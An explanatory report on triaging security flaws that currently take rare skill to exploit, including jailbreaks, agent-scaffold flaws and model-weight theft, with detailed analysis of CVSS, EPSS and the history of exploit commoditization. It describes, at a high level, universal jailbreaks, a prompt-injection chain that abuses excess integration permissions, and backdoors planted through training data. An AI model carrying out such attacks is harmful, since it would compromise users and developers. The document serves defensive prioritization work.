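# How to prioritize AI security flaws that now take rare skill to exploit

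## What is being triaged and why attack difficulty matters

In computer security, triage means deciding which reported flaws to fix first, which to fix later and which to leave unfixed. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness that lets someone make a system do something it should prevent. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw. AI developers triage flaws as other software companies do, but some of the flaws are unfamiliar: ways to prompt a model past its safeguards, weaknesses in the software that gives a model its tools and permissions, and openings that could let someone steal or corrupt the model itself.

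The queue sometimes contains a flaw that would do grave damage but that only a handful of people could exploit today. An attack that takes rare expertise or large resources is called a high-skill attack. The team has to decide whether to spend engineering time fixing the flaw while easier attacks are already under way. Difficulty is the main reason to delay the fix, but it is also the part of the estimate most likely to change, because a published tool, a leak or an AI model can turn an expert's technique into something others can run with little skill or money, a process called commoditization.

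### Why teams cannot fix everything

Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, examined the issue trackers of Apache and Mozilla, two large open-source software organisations. About 94% of new Apache issues and nearly all new Mozilla ones joined queues where work arrives at least as fast as maintainers finish it. These trackers cover bugs of all kinds, but fixes for security flaws already under attack are also falling behind. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, tracked flaws from the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities across the customers of the security firm Qualys. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after the government listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. Defenders closed more instances than in any earlier year, but the number to close had grown faster, from 68.7 million to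 527.3 million over four years.

The order of work therefore matters a good deal. When Stucke replayed the records at the same capacity but with the most severe items first, critical items waited 227 days less at Apache and 59 days less at Mozilla. These reductions are modelled, and they depend on prioritizing only a few items, because reordering a queue adds no capacity.

### Severity, likelihood and risk

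Severity is how much harm a flaw allows if someone exploits it. Exploitation likelihood is the chance that someone does so within a stated period, such as the next 30 days or the next year. Most definitions collected in NIST's *risk*, a glossary entry of the US standards institute, make risk a function of these two quantities, and the usual way to combine them is to multiply likelihood by loss. With invented figures for the coming year:

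- Grave flaw that needs a rare expert: 0.1% × $100 million = $100,000
- Ordinary flaw that is easy to exploit: 20% × $2 million = $400,000

The grave flaw ranks second even though it would do fifty times as much damage as the ordinary one. That ranking is correct today. But suppose that in March someone publishes a tool for exploiting the grave flaw, and the chance of an attack rises to 5%. Its expected loss becomes $5 million, more than twelve times that of the ordinary flaw, although the severity of both is unchanged.

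One definition NIST lists ties likelihood to how easy a flaw is to exploit and how often attackers currently strike. A flaw that only a few experts can exploit, and that nobody is exploiting, will rate low on both. How far a team can rely on that low rating depends on how long the fix would take.

### What a patch is, and how long it takes

Lead time is the time from starting work on a fix to having it in place everywhere it is needed. It varies greatly for AI systems because each kind of flaw needs a different kind of fix.

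A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain rather than just one. The developer responds by retraining a classifier, a smaller model that screens for and blocks dangerous prompts or answers, because there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this work at the Chinese security company Sangfor. Handling each new threat by hand took from a few days to a couple of weeks, and the team could handle only three or four a month. An automated pipeline cut the cycle to 16–24 hours, with about two hours of human effort, and resolved 14 of 15 new threat scenarios in two months without a human taking over. Staff still have to recognise a new technique and supply at least 30 examples of it before the pipeline can start.

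*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) assumes that a day passes between rounds of jailbreak patching. But these patches become less effective over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a detector trained on one month of data got worse over the following nine months as jailbreaks changed, so the developer has to keep retraining it.

Real cases can take longer. After a report of a way around the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the behaviour. The US government had meanwhile imposed export controls that forced the company to suspend the model, and it lifted them 19 days later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That interval includes time for a government decision, so it is a poor measure of training time. Quick retraining will not stop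 some jailbreaks. Anthropic allows for cases in which the technique exploits a fundamental capability of the model and a fix will take a long time. The remaining option may be to retrain the main model, which Ming and colleagues call costly to repeat. They don't say how long it takes, but weeks to months is a sensible planning assumption.

An agent scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and instructions. Patching a scaffold is more familiar work, such as changing code or removing permissions. In *Vulnerability Prioritization Is Broken*, Stephens describes an attack that begins with prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's interest. The model then uses an integration that has more permissions than it needs, and from there the attacker gets through a badly isolated plugin into internal systems.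 Removing the excess permissions would stop this attack even if the model still followed the hidden instructions.

Days are a fair estimate of how long a developer takes to fix code it runs itself. *Only 9% of Organizations Patch Critical Vulnerabilities in 24 Hours* (Alger, 2026) reports a survey of more than 900 security practitioners about applications in general, in which 9% fix high-severity flaws in production within a day and 74% within one to seven days. If customers run their own copies of the scaffold, the developer also has to wait for them to install the fix. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* cites the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which puts the median time to patch at 43 days, up from 32. In the meantime the flaw is an N-day, which means it is public and usually has a patch but is not yet fixed on every system.

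Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. If the flaw lets someone copy the weights, the developer has to harden its infrastructure by giving fewer people access, separating networks and perhaps changing hardware. If the flaw is in the weights themselves, such as a hidden behaviour planted through the training data, the developer has to retrain the model. There are few firm figures on how long either fix takes. It is reasonable to assume months for infrastructure that a company must buy, install and teach its staff to use, and the most demanding protections could take years. A fix that arrives after a theft does little about that theft, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

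These differences affect what enters the queue. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the vulnerability disclosure policies of AI vendors. Nine of the ten positions they found on model extraction, the theft of a model's parameters or design, were to accept reports of it, compared with 10 of 14 for prompt injection and 3 of 11 for jailbreaks. The numbers are small, but some vendors gave their reasons. Google wrote that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", and OpenAI excluded some issues because they "cannot be fixed directly". Some vendors take such reports through a separate channel, but where there is none, a serious jailbreak may never reach the people who do the triage.

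### Four things "difficult" can mean

An attack reported as difficult may require rare knowledge, a lot of labour or computing, special access, or luck. A team should record which, because a tool or an AI model removes some of these obstacles and barely reduces others.

In the evaluation method of Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, evaluators give an attack separate points for elapsed time, expertise, inside knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. A total of up to 9 means that an attacker with "Basic" potential can succeed, 20 to 24 requires "High" potential, and 25 or more is "Beyond High". The factors can partly replace one another, as when better equipment saves time. Common Criteria acknowledges that the point values have no mathematical proof.

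Rare knowledge is the obstacle that a published tool removes most completely. The European version for smartcards, ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), distinguishes experts, who can invent and adapt techniques, from proficient attackers, who can adjust settings as a manual describes. A good script lets a proficient attacker do an expert's work. Anthropic points out that jailbreaks involve two kinds of expertise, skill at getting the model to answer and enough knowledge of the field, such as cyberattacks, to use the answer. A published prompt supplies only the first, unless the model's answers are good enough to replace the second. Inside knowledge is a different obstacle, which a leak can remove overnight. Common Criteria evaluators give up to 11 points for a closely held secret, compared with 8 for a team of experts in several fields. An AI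 model may be able to infer some secrets from a product's visible behaviour, but not others.

Labour can also be automated. Stephens argues, partly from his own work as a security tester, that AI can now combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, which used to take skill and time. The need for computing power is harder to remove, because a program can use processors more efficiently but somebody still has to pay for them. The important question is whether these resources are needed once or for every attack. ENISA therefore has evaluators score the first creation of an attack separately from its repetition by somebody else, "once a script is published on the Internet". If the first attacker extracts a master key common to all the devices, repetition scores no points. A universal jailbreak is somewhat similar, because one person may search for months, but everyone who obtains the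 result skips the search. ENISA assumes the worst case, in which attackers share everything, but notes that rival criminal groups may not.

A tool cannot supply special access, such as an employee's credentials or physical presence, but the need for such access may be less of a barrier than it looks. In one test, Stephens found three bugs, rated medium, low and informational, that together yielded credentials for the client's cloud environment. An attack that "needs internal access" stays difficult only while no other flaw provides that access. The developer can also provide it by changing the product, for example by connecting an AI agent to an inbox that strangers can write to. Similarly, when a vendor combines two components, Common Criteria evaluators have to check again whether an assumption that made an old flaw harmless still holds, such as that a certain service is switched off.

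The basic Common Criteria scoring leaves out luck, although an evaluator may cite it to justify a different rating. Much of what looks like luck is a matter of making enough attempts. The standard gives the example of a four-digit pass number with 5,026 permitted values. At 60 guesses an hour, an attacker needs about 42 hours on average, and the whole attack scores one point. A jailbreak that works once in a thousand attempts is similar if attempts take little effort and nobody is counting them. If success depends on a condition the attacker cannot influence, such as an unusual setting on the victim's machine, automation does not improve the odds against that victim, but it can help the attacker find other victims who have the setting.

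The table applies the Common Criteria points to two invented attacks, before and after someone publishes a tool. The first attack works remotely, while the second needs at least a month of access to the system.

| Factor | Remote, expert | Remote, with tool | Long access, expert | Long access, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 (two months) | 0 (one day) | 7 (two months) | 4 (one month) |
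| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Inside knowledge | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Equipment | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 20 (High) | 0 (Basic) | 30 (Beyond High) | 14 (Moderate) |

Both attacks lose most of their difficulty, but only the remote one becomes available to practically anybody.

### Two opposite mistakes

It is a mistake to ignore an attack until it is common, though a team is usually right to deal with common attacks before rare ones. Attackers exploit only a small fraction of published flaws, a finding by Allodi and Massacci that *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) uses to argue for selective fixing. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) adds that attackers choose by cost, and that known flaws, late patches and exposed equipment remain central to the exploitation seen in companies.

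The policy fails when the attack spreads faster than the team can finish the fix. The team has time to watch for early signs if the fix takes a day, as retraining a classifier might, but not if it takes a year, as protecting the weights might. For slow fixes, the relevant likelihood is that of an attack at any point before the fix is finished. Past incidents are a weak guide to that likelihood because they reflect what attackers found worthwhile while the skill was still scarce. Stephens thinks this scarcity made it safe to leave minor flaws at the bottom of the queue.

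The opposite mistake is to treat every conceivable attack as urgent. In a test reported in *Orchestrated Vulnerability Management for Heterogeneous Networks* (2026), a rule based only on CVSS, the standard severity score, marked 420 flaws for immediate repair, and 336 of them had no record of exploitation. A model that also used evidence of exploitation cut the list to 103 and kept every exploited flaw. This is strong evidence against sorting by severity alone, but it is of little help with high-skill attacks, because there is little or no evidence of exploitation when hardly anyone can yet carry out the attack.

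Over-reacting to a theoretical attack takes time away from fixing flaws that attackers are exploiting now. Organisations remediate only 26% of the flaws on the government's exploited list, according to Verizon figures cited by Tenable. In 2025, defenders in the Qualys data patched 63.7 million instances of flaws before the government listed them, 30% more than the year before. But the total workload grew by 78%, so the share they patched early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

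## How CVSS and exploit forecasts treat difficult attacks

Most teams start from published scores when they estimate severity and likelihood. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, and the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. These scores generally exist only for flaws listed in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Neither system measures how rare the skill needed for an attack is, but both can lower the priority of a difficult attack.

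### The arithmetic of CVSS version 3.1

FIRST, a US non-profit that helps computer security incident response teams, owns CVSS. In version 3.1, which dates from 2019 and remains in wide use, an analyst assigns a value to each of eight base metrics. Four describe the attack: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to take part. Three describe the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The last, scope, records whether the damage reaches components under a different security authority. Every value has a fixed constant. If the scope does not change, the formulas are:

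- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
- Base score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10 (or 0 if there is no impact)

Consider a flaw in an internet-facing service that needs no account and no action by a user, and that gives the attacker complete control. Network access, no privileges and no user interaction each have the constant 0.85, and each high loss has 0.56. Impact is therefore 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87. The rest depends on whether the analyst rates attack complexity low (0.77) or high (0.44):

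- Low complexity: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. Adding 5.87 gives 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.
- High complexity: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22. Adding 5.87 gives 8.09, which rounds up to 8.1.

The first score is "critical" (9.0 or more) and the second is "high" (7.0 to 8.9). High complexity cuts the exploitability part by 43% but the whole score by only 17%, because the formula adds exploitability to impact. Unlike an expected-loss calculation, CVSS therefore cannot give a very unlikely attack a score near zero. If the same flaw also required physical contact, administrator privileges and a user's help, it would still score 6.0, because impact alone contributes 5.87.

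Version 3.1 also has optional temporal metrics, which adjust the score as circumstances change. One of them, exploit code maturity, multiplies the base score by 0.91 when no exploit code exists or the exploit is only theoretical. The multiplier rises to 1 once reliable, easy-to-use tools are widely available. The table applies this multiplier to the two versions of the flaw and keeps the other temporal metrics at 1.

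| State of exploit code | Multiplier | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproven | 0.91 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| Proof of concept | 0.94 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| Functional | 0.97 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| High (easy-to-use tools) | 1 | 9.8 | 8.1 |

When an attack on the difficult flaw goes from theoretical to a tool that anybody can run, the flaw's CVSS score rises by 0.7 points and stays in the same severity band. In the previous section's invented example, a published tool raised the chance of attack fifty-fold.

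### Whether CVSS assumes that skilled attackers are rare

The CVSS base score gives little weight to how few attackers have the skill to exploit a flaw, though people often complain that CVSS marks flaws down for this. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and has advanced knowledge of the target's weaknesses, including its usual configuration and default defences. If an attack works reliably every time, its complexity is low, "independent of the attacker's knowledge or capabilities". FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) lists the assumption about advanced knowledge among the clarifications that came with version 3.1.

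CVSS rates attack complexity as high when an attack depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control, so the attacker must put measurable effort into preparation or execution before expecting success. A flaw that only five people in the world know how to exploit would therefore score 9.8 if their method worked every time. Of the obstacles described in the previous section, the base metrics account for special access, luck and, to some extent, labour, but not rare knowledge.

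The complaint is stronger against other parts of the system. FIRST justifies scoring network attacks higher on the grounds that more people could carry them out, although it counts people with access, whatever their skill. The exploit code multiplier does take skill into account, because easy-to-use code lets unskilled people attack. It lowers the score by at most 9%, and most published scores leave it out because publishers typically give only the base metrics.

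Larger distortions come from how organisations use the score. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk", and FIRST's guide acknowledges concerns that people use the base score where they need a full risk assessment. The guide also describes a payment-card industry rule that required merchants to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. Under version 3.1, a flaw with full impact scores at least 6.0, so the rule treats the easiest and hardest attacks with that impact alike. Sorting by score, in contrast, can give attack difficulty too much influence. If a team works down from the highest score and runs out of time at 9.0, the difference between 9.8 and 8.1 determines whether anybody looks at the flaw.

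Scoring flaws one at a time can also make an attack look harder than it is. FIRST allows analysts to score a chain by combining the easier entry conditions of one flaw with the greater impact of another. In its example, one flaw gives full control but needs a local account, and scores 7.8. The other can be exploited remotely without an account, but needs a user's help and does limited damage, and scores 6.3. Together they score 8.8. Analysts may publish the chained score but are not required to look for chains, and Stephens expects AI to make finding them much easier.

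### What version 4.0 changed

CVSS version 4.0 appeared in November 2023. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the old "high" complexity rating gave the same penalty to obstacles of very different sizes. For example, it takes real engineering to get past address space layout randomization, a defence that makes it hard to predict where a program keeps things in memory. With a race condition, the attacker may only have to repeat the attack until the timing happens to work.

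CVSS 4.0 splits the earlier attack complexity metric in two. Attack complexity now covers the work of evading defences, and attack requirements covers conditions that arise from how the system runs, such as timing. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) excludes the time or number of attempts an attack takes from complexity, and still assumes that the attacker has advanced knowledge of the target.

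This distinction is useful for high-skill attacks because repeating an attempt is easier to automate than evading a defence. But the final score doesn't show it. Under the specification's scoring rules, a flaw with only one of these obstacles gets the same score as an otherwise identical flaw with only the other, and having both may not lower the score further. In an example from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, a flaw scores 7.7 after a defence makes the attack more complex, and still scores 7.7 when the analyst adds attack requirements. To see which obstacle applies, a team has to read the vector string, the line of abbreviations that records each metric.

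The change that matters most for commoditization is to the old exploit code metric, now called exploit maturity. It has three values:

- **Attacked:** there are reports of attacks, or tools that simplify exploitation are available, publicly or privately.
- **Proof of concept:** exploit code is public, but there is no knowledge of attacks or of simplifying tools.
- **Unreported:** there is no knowledge of public exploit code, attacks or simplifying tools.

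If nobody enters a value, the calculation uses the worst case, "attacked". FIRST notes that only 3–5% of flaws with CVE identifiers have known exploits, so this default overstates the threat for most of them. It is a useful safeguard for high-skill flaws, though, because their scores aren't lowered until somebody records that no exploit is known.

After that the discount can be far larger than the old 9%. In FIRST's example, the score falls from 9.3 to 5.4 to reflect one system's defences. Setting exploit maturity to its lowest value then lowers it to 2.0, which moves it from "medium" to "low". If a toolkit appeared the next day, the correct score would be 5.4 again, even though neither the flaw nor the defences had changed. Version 4.0 can therefore reflect commoditization much better than 3.1 if someone keeps the entry up to date. FIRST leaves this to the organisation that uses the score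 and recommends updating as often as possible, but sets no timetable.

The specification is less clear about what counts as a tool that simplifies exploitation. Its example is an exploit toolkit, but a general AI model that can write the exploit on request arguably fits the wording too. A cautious team could rate a flaw "attacked" if such a model writes a working exploit for it in a test.

Version 4.0 also has two supplemental metrics that are closely related to this kind of triage but do not affect the score. One records whether attackers could automate the attack, and the other records how much effort users need to respond, up to physically replacing equipment.

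### The critics and the defence

In a 2014 case-control study, one of the best-known criticisms of CVSS, Allodi and Massacci found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high score was about as effective as picking flaws at random. Proof-of-concept code was a better guide, and an exploit on the black market was better still. In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University objected that organisations were using a severity score as if it measured risk. They also argued that nobody had justified the formula, which turns ordered labels such as "low" and "high" into numbers and does arithmetic with them.

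FIRST's account of the formula partly supports the second objection. For version 3.1, FIRST had experts assign real flaws to severity levels, then adjusted the formula's constants to match, accepting deviations of up to 0.5 points. A combination of metric values that the experts considered "high" could therefore score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. A difficult flaw gains 0.7 points when its exploit becomes a common tool, which is barely more than this tolerance.

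Version 4.0 dropped the formula. According to FIRST, it grouped about 15 million combinations of metrics into 270 sets and asked experts which of two sets was more severe. It then ranked the sets with Elo, the method used to rank chess players. Five members of the working group marked the boundaries between severity levels, and the group averaged the results. The origin of the numbers is clearer now, but they are still based on expert opinion about severity rather than records of attacks. FIRST thanks both Massacci and Spring, among other members, for contributing to the new version.

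The defence of CVSS is that it was never meant to forecast attacks. The vendor supplies a base score that assumes a reasonable worst case, and each organisation is supposed to add what it knows about current threats and its own systems. This is a fair answer to the charge that the standard misjudges risk, but a less convincing defence of the scores people see, which usually lack those additions. FIRST itself writes that base scores from vulnerability scanners are correct but of little use for judging the impact on a specific organisation.

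Ratings of the same flaw also differ between professionals, and even for the same person at different times, according to a survey of 196 CVSS users by Wunder and colleagues, summarised in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026). Because attack complexity has only two possible values, a disagreement about it can change a flaw's score by 1.7 points.

### Forecasts of exploitation

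EPSS estimates the probability that a flaw will be exploited, which CVSS does not measure. FIRST publishes a score between 0 and 1 for each flaw in the CVE catalogue and updates it daily. According to Hellsten and colleagues, a machine-learning model uses the flaw's description, references to it, signs that exploit code exists, and attacks recorded by sensors and decoy systems. The model learns from past cases which features tend to accompany exploitation.

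Thirty days is a short period if the fix takes a year. Hellsten and colleagues extend the forecast by assuming that the 30-day probability stays constant:

- One-year probability = 1 − (1 − 30-day probability)^(365/30)

If the 30-day probability of exploitation stays constant, a flaw at 0.1% has a 1.2% probability of being exploited within a year, and one at 1% has an 11.5% probability. The authors call this assumption naive, and it is the formula's main weakness for high-skill attacks. Suppose the 30-day probability starts at 0.1% and a tool published after 90 days raises it to 5%. The probability over the year is then about 38%, roughly thirty times the formula's 1.2%.

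Microsoft's analysts rate flaws for its Exploitability Index, which the company publishes with its security updates. The ratings are "exploitation detected", "more likely", "less likely" and "unlikely". A flaw is rated "less likely" if attackers could create working exploit code only with difficulty, for instance because it takes expertise or sophisticated timing, and Microsoft has not recently seen them exploit that type of flaw. The complaint about rare skill applies much more to this index than to the CVSS base score, because the need for expertise is an explicit reason to rate a flaw "less likely". If an AI model can supply that expertise, the rating may be out of date even though the flaw hasn't changed.

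### Why a forecast may lag when attacks become cheaper

If a kind of flaw has required expert skill to exploit, a forecasting model's training data will contain few attacks on it, and the model will give new flaws of that kind a low probability of exploitation. Retraining corrects this only after attackers have started exploiting such flaws more often and sensors have recorded the attacks.

Retraining may also be infrequent. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) used daily EPSS forecast files from spring 2025 to the end of April 2026, and every file carried the same model identifier, from March 2025. FIRST began publishing the next version, EPSS v5, on 15 June 2026. The scores changed daily with new information about each flaw, but the patterns of attacker behavior the model had learned probably stayed the same for about 15 months.

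The daily inputs can partly compensate, because the score can rise quickly once somebody publishes exploit code or sensors detect an attack. CVE-2025-68613, published on 19 December 2025, had an EPSS score of 0.035 after seven days and 0.638 after thirty. The US government added it to its catalogue of known exploited flaws on 11 March 2026, so anyone following EPSS could have seen the rise weeks before the listing. However, the catalogue does not record when exploitation began, and the score may have risen because attacks were already under way. A private tool, or an attacker's discovery that an AI model can write the exploit, leaves no public trace for EPSS to use.

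Earlier data suggest that late warnings are common. In a 2025 study that Hellsten and colleagues summarise, Koscinski and colleagues found that only 19.9% of flaws that attackers later exploited had ever exceeded an EPSS score of 0.5. That figure overstates the problem, because exploitation is so uncommon that a score of 0.1 can already be a strong warning. But more than 22% of the flaws had no score at all before exploitation, so defenders had no EPSS warning for them.

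*FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) tested whether CVSS and EPSS scores predict which flaws AI agents can exploit. The system built a small application around each vulnerable software package and then attacked it, for $1.50 per flaw. It triggered or exploited 67.8% of 603 flaws, and the rate was about the same in every EPSS and CVSS band. However, the system never got a working application to attack for 179 of the flaws, and the agents failed against only 15 of the 424 applications that did work. With so few failed attacks, the experiment can hardly show which flaws are harder for an AI attacker, or whether the scores reflect that difficulty. It also excluded memory-corruption flaws in native code, and the applications were deliberately easy to exploit. The results support the more modest conclusion that a low EPSS score does not guarantee that an AI agent would fail.

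### Two comparisons from 2026

Martinuz and Ceravolo asked how well each score would serve a team that can examine only 5% of new flaws. They reconstructed the scores as they stood 30 days after publication, excluded flaws already on the government's list of exploited flaws, and took the top 5% by each score. They then counted how many of these were added to the list in the following 180 days.

| | Published March–December 2025 | Published January–March 2026 |
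|---|---|---|
| Eligible flaws | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws selected by each score | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later added to the exploited list | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, caught by CVSS | 5 (possible range 3–9) | 4 (possible range 1–5) |
| Of these, caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |

The results are given as ranges because so many flaws score exactly 9.8 that CVSS alone is not enough to choose between them. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws had that score, but there were only 1,678 places for them. The researchers selected the flaws published first, and the ranges show what other choices could have produced. EPSS was clearly better in the 2025 group, since even the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have caught only nine. The 2026 group is too small, and too dependent on how the ties are broken, to show which is better.

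A random 5% of the 2025 flaws would have caught two of the 40 on average. CVSS caught five, so in this sample it did somewhat better than random selection, the baseline Allodi and Massacci used. Neither score did well, since more than half of the flaws that reached the exploited list were in neither selection. The list is incomplete, because attackers may exploit flaws that never get onto it.

No flaw rated as having high attack complexity could have made either CVSS selection, because the cutoff was 9.8. Under the version 3.1 formula, such a flaw can score at most 9.0, and only if the damage spreads to other components. Doubling the number of flaws selected would not have helped, because the cutoff remained at 9.8. When a team has time only for the top of the list, a seemingly mild penalty excludes these flaws entirely. An attack that takes rare knowledge but works reliably avoids the penalty,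 because its complexity is rated low.

Hellsten and colleagues studied how well scores agree with each other rather than how well they predict. They reconstructed the network from the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid and gathered 659 records of flaws in the kinds of software that network might contain. They compared EPSS, two older versions of CVSS, SSVC (a decision tree that produces an action instead of a number) and IronMiner, a proprietary threat score from Lockheed Martin, where three of the authors work.

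For the 113 flaws with scores in both CVSS versions, the average score was 6.37 in version 2 and 7.55 in version 3. The typical difference for a single flaw was 1.52 points, and the largest was 5.7. The exploitability part of the score runs up to 10 in version 2 but only to 3.9 in version 3, so the average difference of 5.37 points between them means little. The exploitability rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.86. EPSS, extended to a year, agreed fairly well with IronMiner (0.77), and both agreed only moderately with CVSS.

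The median EPSS score was 0.03 for a 30-day forecast and 0.35 for a one-year forecast. SSVC put 621 of the 659 records in its lowest category and only two in its highest. The study shows that the choice of score changes the order of work, but not which order is best, because it did not check the rankings against later attacks. Koscinski and colleagues had found similar disagreement between scoring systems on 600 flaws from Microsoft's monthly updates in 2024. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four systems they compared (CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index). EPSS flagged very few flaws, while the other three put too many in their high-priority categories.

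Combining the scores is an obvious response, and Hellsten and colleagues propose two ways to do it, which they describe as rules of thumb that still need validation. One multiplies the CVSS score by a number for the SSVC category, divided by 10, and then by 1 + EPSS. Take a difficult flaw with a CVSS score of 8.1 in the lowest SSVC category, which counts as 2:

- EPSS at 0.1%: 8.1 × 0.2 × 1.001 = 1.62
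- EPSS at 5%: 8.1 × 0.2 × 1.05 = 1.70

A fifty-fold rise in the probability has raised the priority by only 5%. Only a change of SSVC category would move the flaw far up the queue, so under this formula commoditization affects priority mainly when someone reclassifies the flaw.

### Fewer second opinions on CVSS scores

NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has long added its own CVSS scores to entries in the CVE catalogue. Martinuz and Ceravolo report that in April 2026 NIST announced it would no longer routinely do so when the organisation that assigned the CVE identifier had already supplied a score. That organisation is often the product's vendor. Flaws on the government's list of exploited vulnerabilities were already getting priority.

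Other sources already supplied 76% of the CVSS scores that Martinuz and Ceravolo used for the 2025 group and 65% for the 2026 group. When they ignored those scores, CVSS caught one later-exploited flaw in the 2025 group, down from five, and none in the 2026 group, down from four.

When an attack is rated as highly complex, a second, independent rating helps check that judgement. A vendor might be tempted to choose the rating that makes its product look safer, although ratings can be too high as well as too low. For CVE-2025-68613, the outside provider gave a score of 9.9 and NIST later gave 8.8. Teams that depend on these scores should record who assigned them and, for serious flaws, rate the attack complexity themselves.

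### Where AI flaws fit badly

Most jailbreaks never receive a CVE identifier, so EPSS makes no forecast for them. The CVE catalogue works best for a flaw in a particular version of a product, which users can look up and patch. A jailbreak of a hosted model usually has no faulty component to name, and the developer changes the safeguards centrally, so users have nothing to install. Vendors assign many of the identifiers for their own products, and Piao and colleagues found that few vendor policies accept jailbreak reports as vulnerabilities. Even if a jailbreak had an identifier, the usual sensors would miss most of the attacks, because the evidence is in the developer's own logs.

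CVSS is a poor measure of a jailbreak's severity. If a universal jailbreak gets a model to give dangerous instructions but doesn't expose data, alter the system or interrupt the service, all three impact values are "none" and the version 3.1 score is 0. If the analyst counts the bypassed safeguard as a minor loss of integrity, a jailbreak that needs no account scores 5.3 at low attack complexity and 3.7 at high. These scores don't reflect what somebody might do with the instructions. Version 4.0 allows for injuries to people, but only where the flaw affects the integrity or availability of a system and the injury is predictable, which suits a medical device better than a chatbot.

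Flaws in agent scaffolds are more often ordinary software flaws that can receive identifiers and scores, and a separate system called AIVSS is an attempt to adapt CVSS to agents. CVSS can also score flaws that expose model weights, but the base score can badly understate their severity. If a remote attack needs no account and lets someone copy the weights without changing or disabling anything, only confidentiality is lost, so the version 3.1 base score at high attack complexity is 5.9, or "medium". The developer can use the environmental metrics to mark confidentiality as critical for the affected system, which raises the score to 7.7. A developer that relies on the published base score would leave a possible theft of its most valuable asset in the middle of the queue.

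## How expert exploits became common tools, and which did not

Neither CVSS nor EPSS forecasts whether a difficult attack will become easy, so a team has to estimate that partly from past cases. Before AI models could write exploits, attacks became easy because experts published their code, rented it out or lost it in a leak, or because the necessary computing power became cheaper. Many other attacks stayed rare, including some that researchers had expected to spread.

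### Published, rented and leaked exploits

In 2003 the security researcher HD Moore released Metasploit, a free framework that packages exploits in a standard form. Before then, people who downloaded exploit code often had to repair it, adapt it to the target and add a payload, the program that runs once the attack succeeds. With Metasploit, an expert does this work once and others select the resulting module from a list.

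Security teams use such tools to test their own systems. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, which draws on data from nearly 500 organisations, found that they took about 10 days longer on average to fix a flaw when exploit code came out first. This contradicts some people's argument that publishing exploits early leads to faster patching. Among exploited flaws, those with published code were exploited nearly 15 times as much as those without. Publication probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because people tend to write code for flaws that are already easy or attractive to exploit.

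Renting an exploit takes even less skill, because the customer doesn't have to run the tool. Blackhole, an exploit kit that appeared in 2010, attacked the browsers of people who visited a compromised web page, choosing an exploit to suit each visitor's software. A year's licence cost about $1,500. Its developer kept the exploits up to date and reportedly set aside $100,000 to buy new ones. The updates stopped after Russian police arrested him in October 2013. A rented attack can therefore become scarce again if it depends on one expert, though in this case criminals soon moved to rival kits.

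A leak can make an attack cheap overnight. EternalBlue was an exploit for Windows file sharing that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed in secret. It became public in the spring of 2017:

- **14 March:** Microsoft released a patch.
- **14 April:** a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.
- **12 May:** the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.
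- **27 June:** NotPetya, a destructive attack that began in Ukraine, used it again.

WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch, but only 28 days after the leak. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, cite research showing that it can take more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable systems. If owners patch at a constant proportional rate and reach 90% in exactly six months, nearly half of the machines are still vulnerable when WannaCry arrives on day 59, and about a quarter when NotPetya arrives on day 105. A team that started patching only after the leak would have been much further behind.

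### A cost forecast that can be checked

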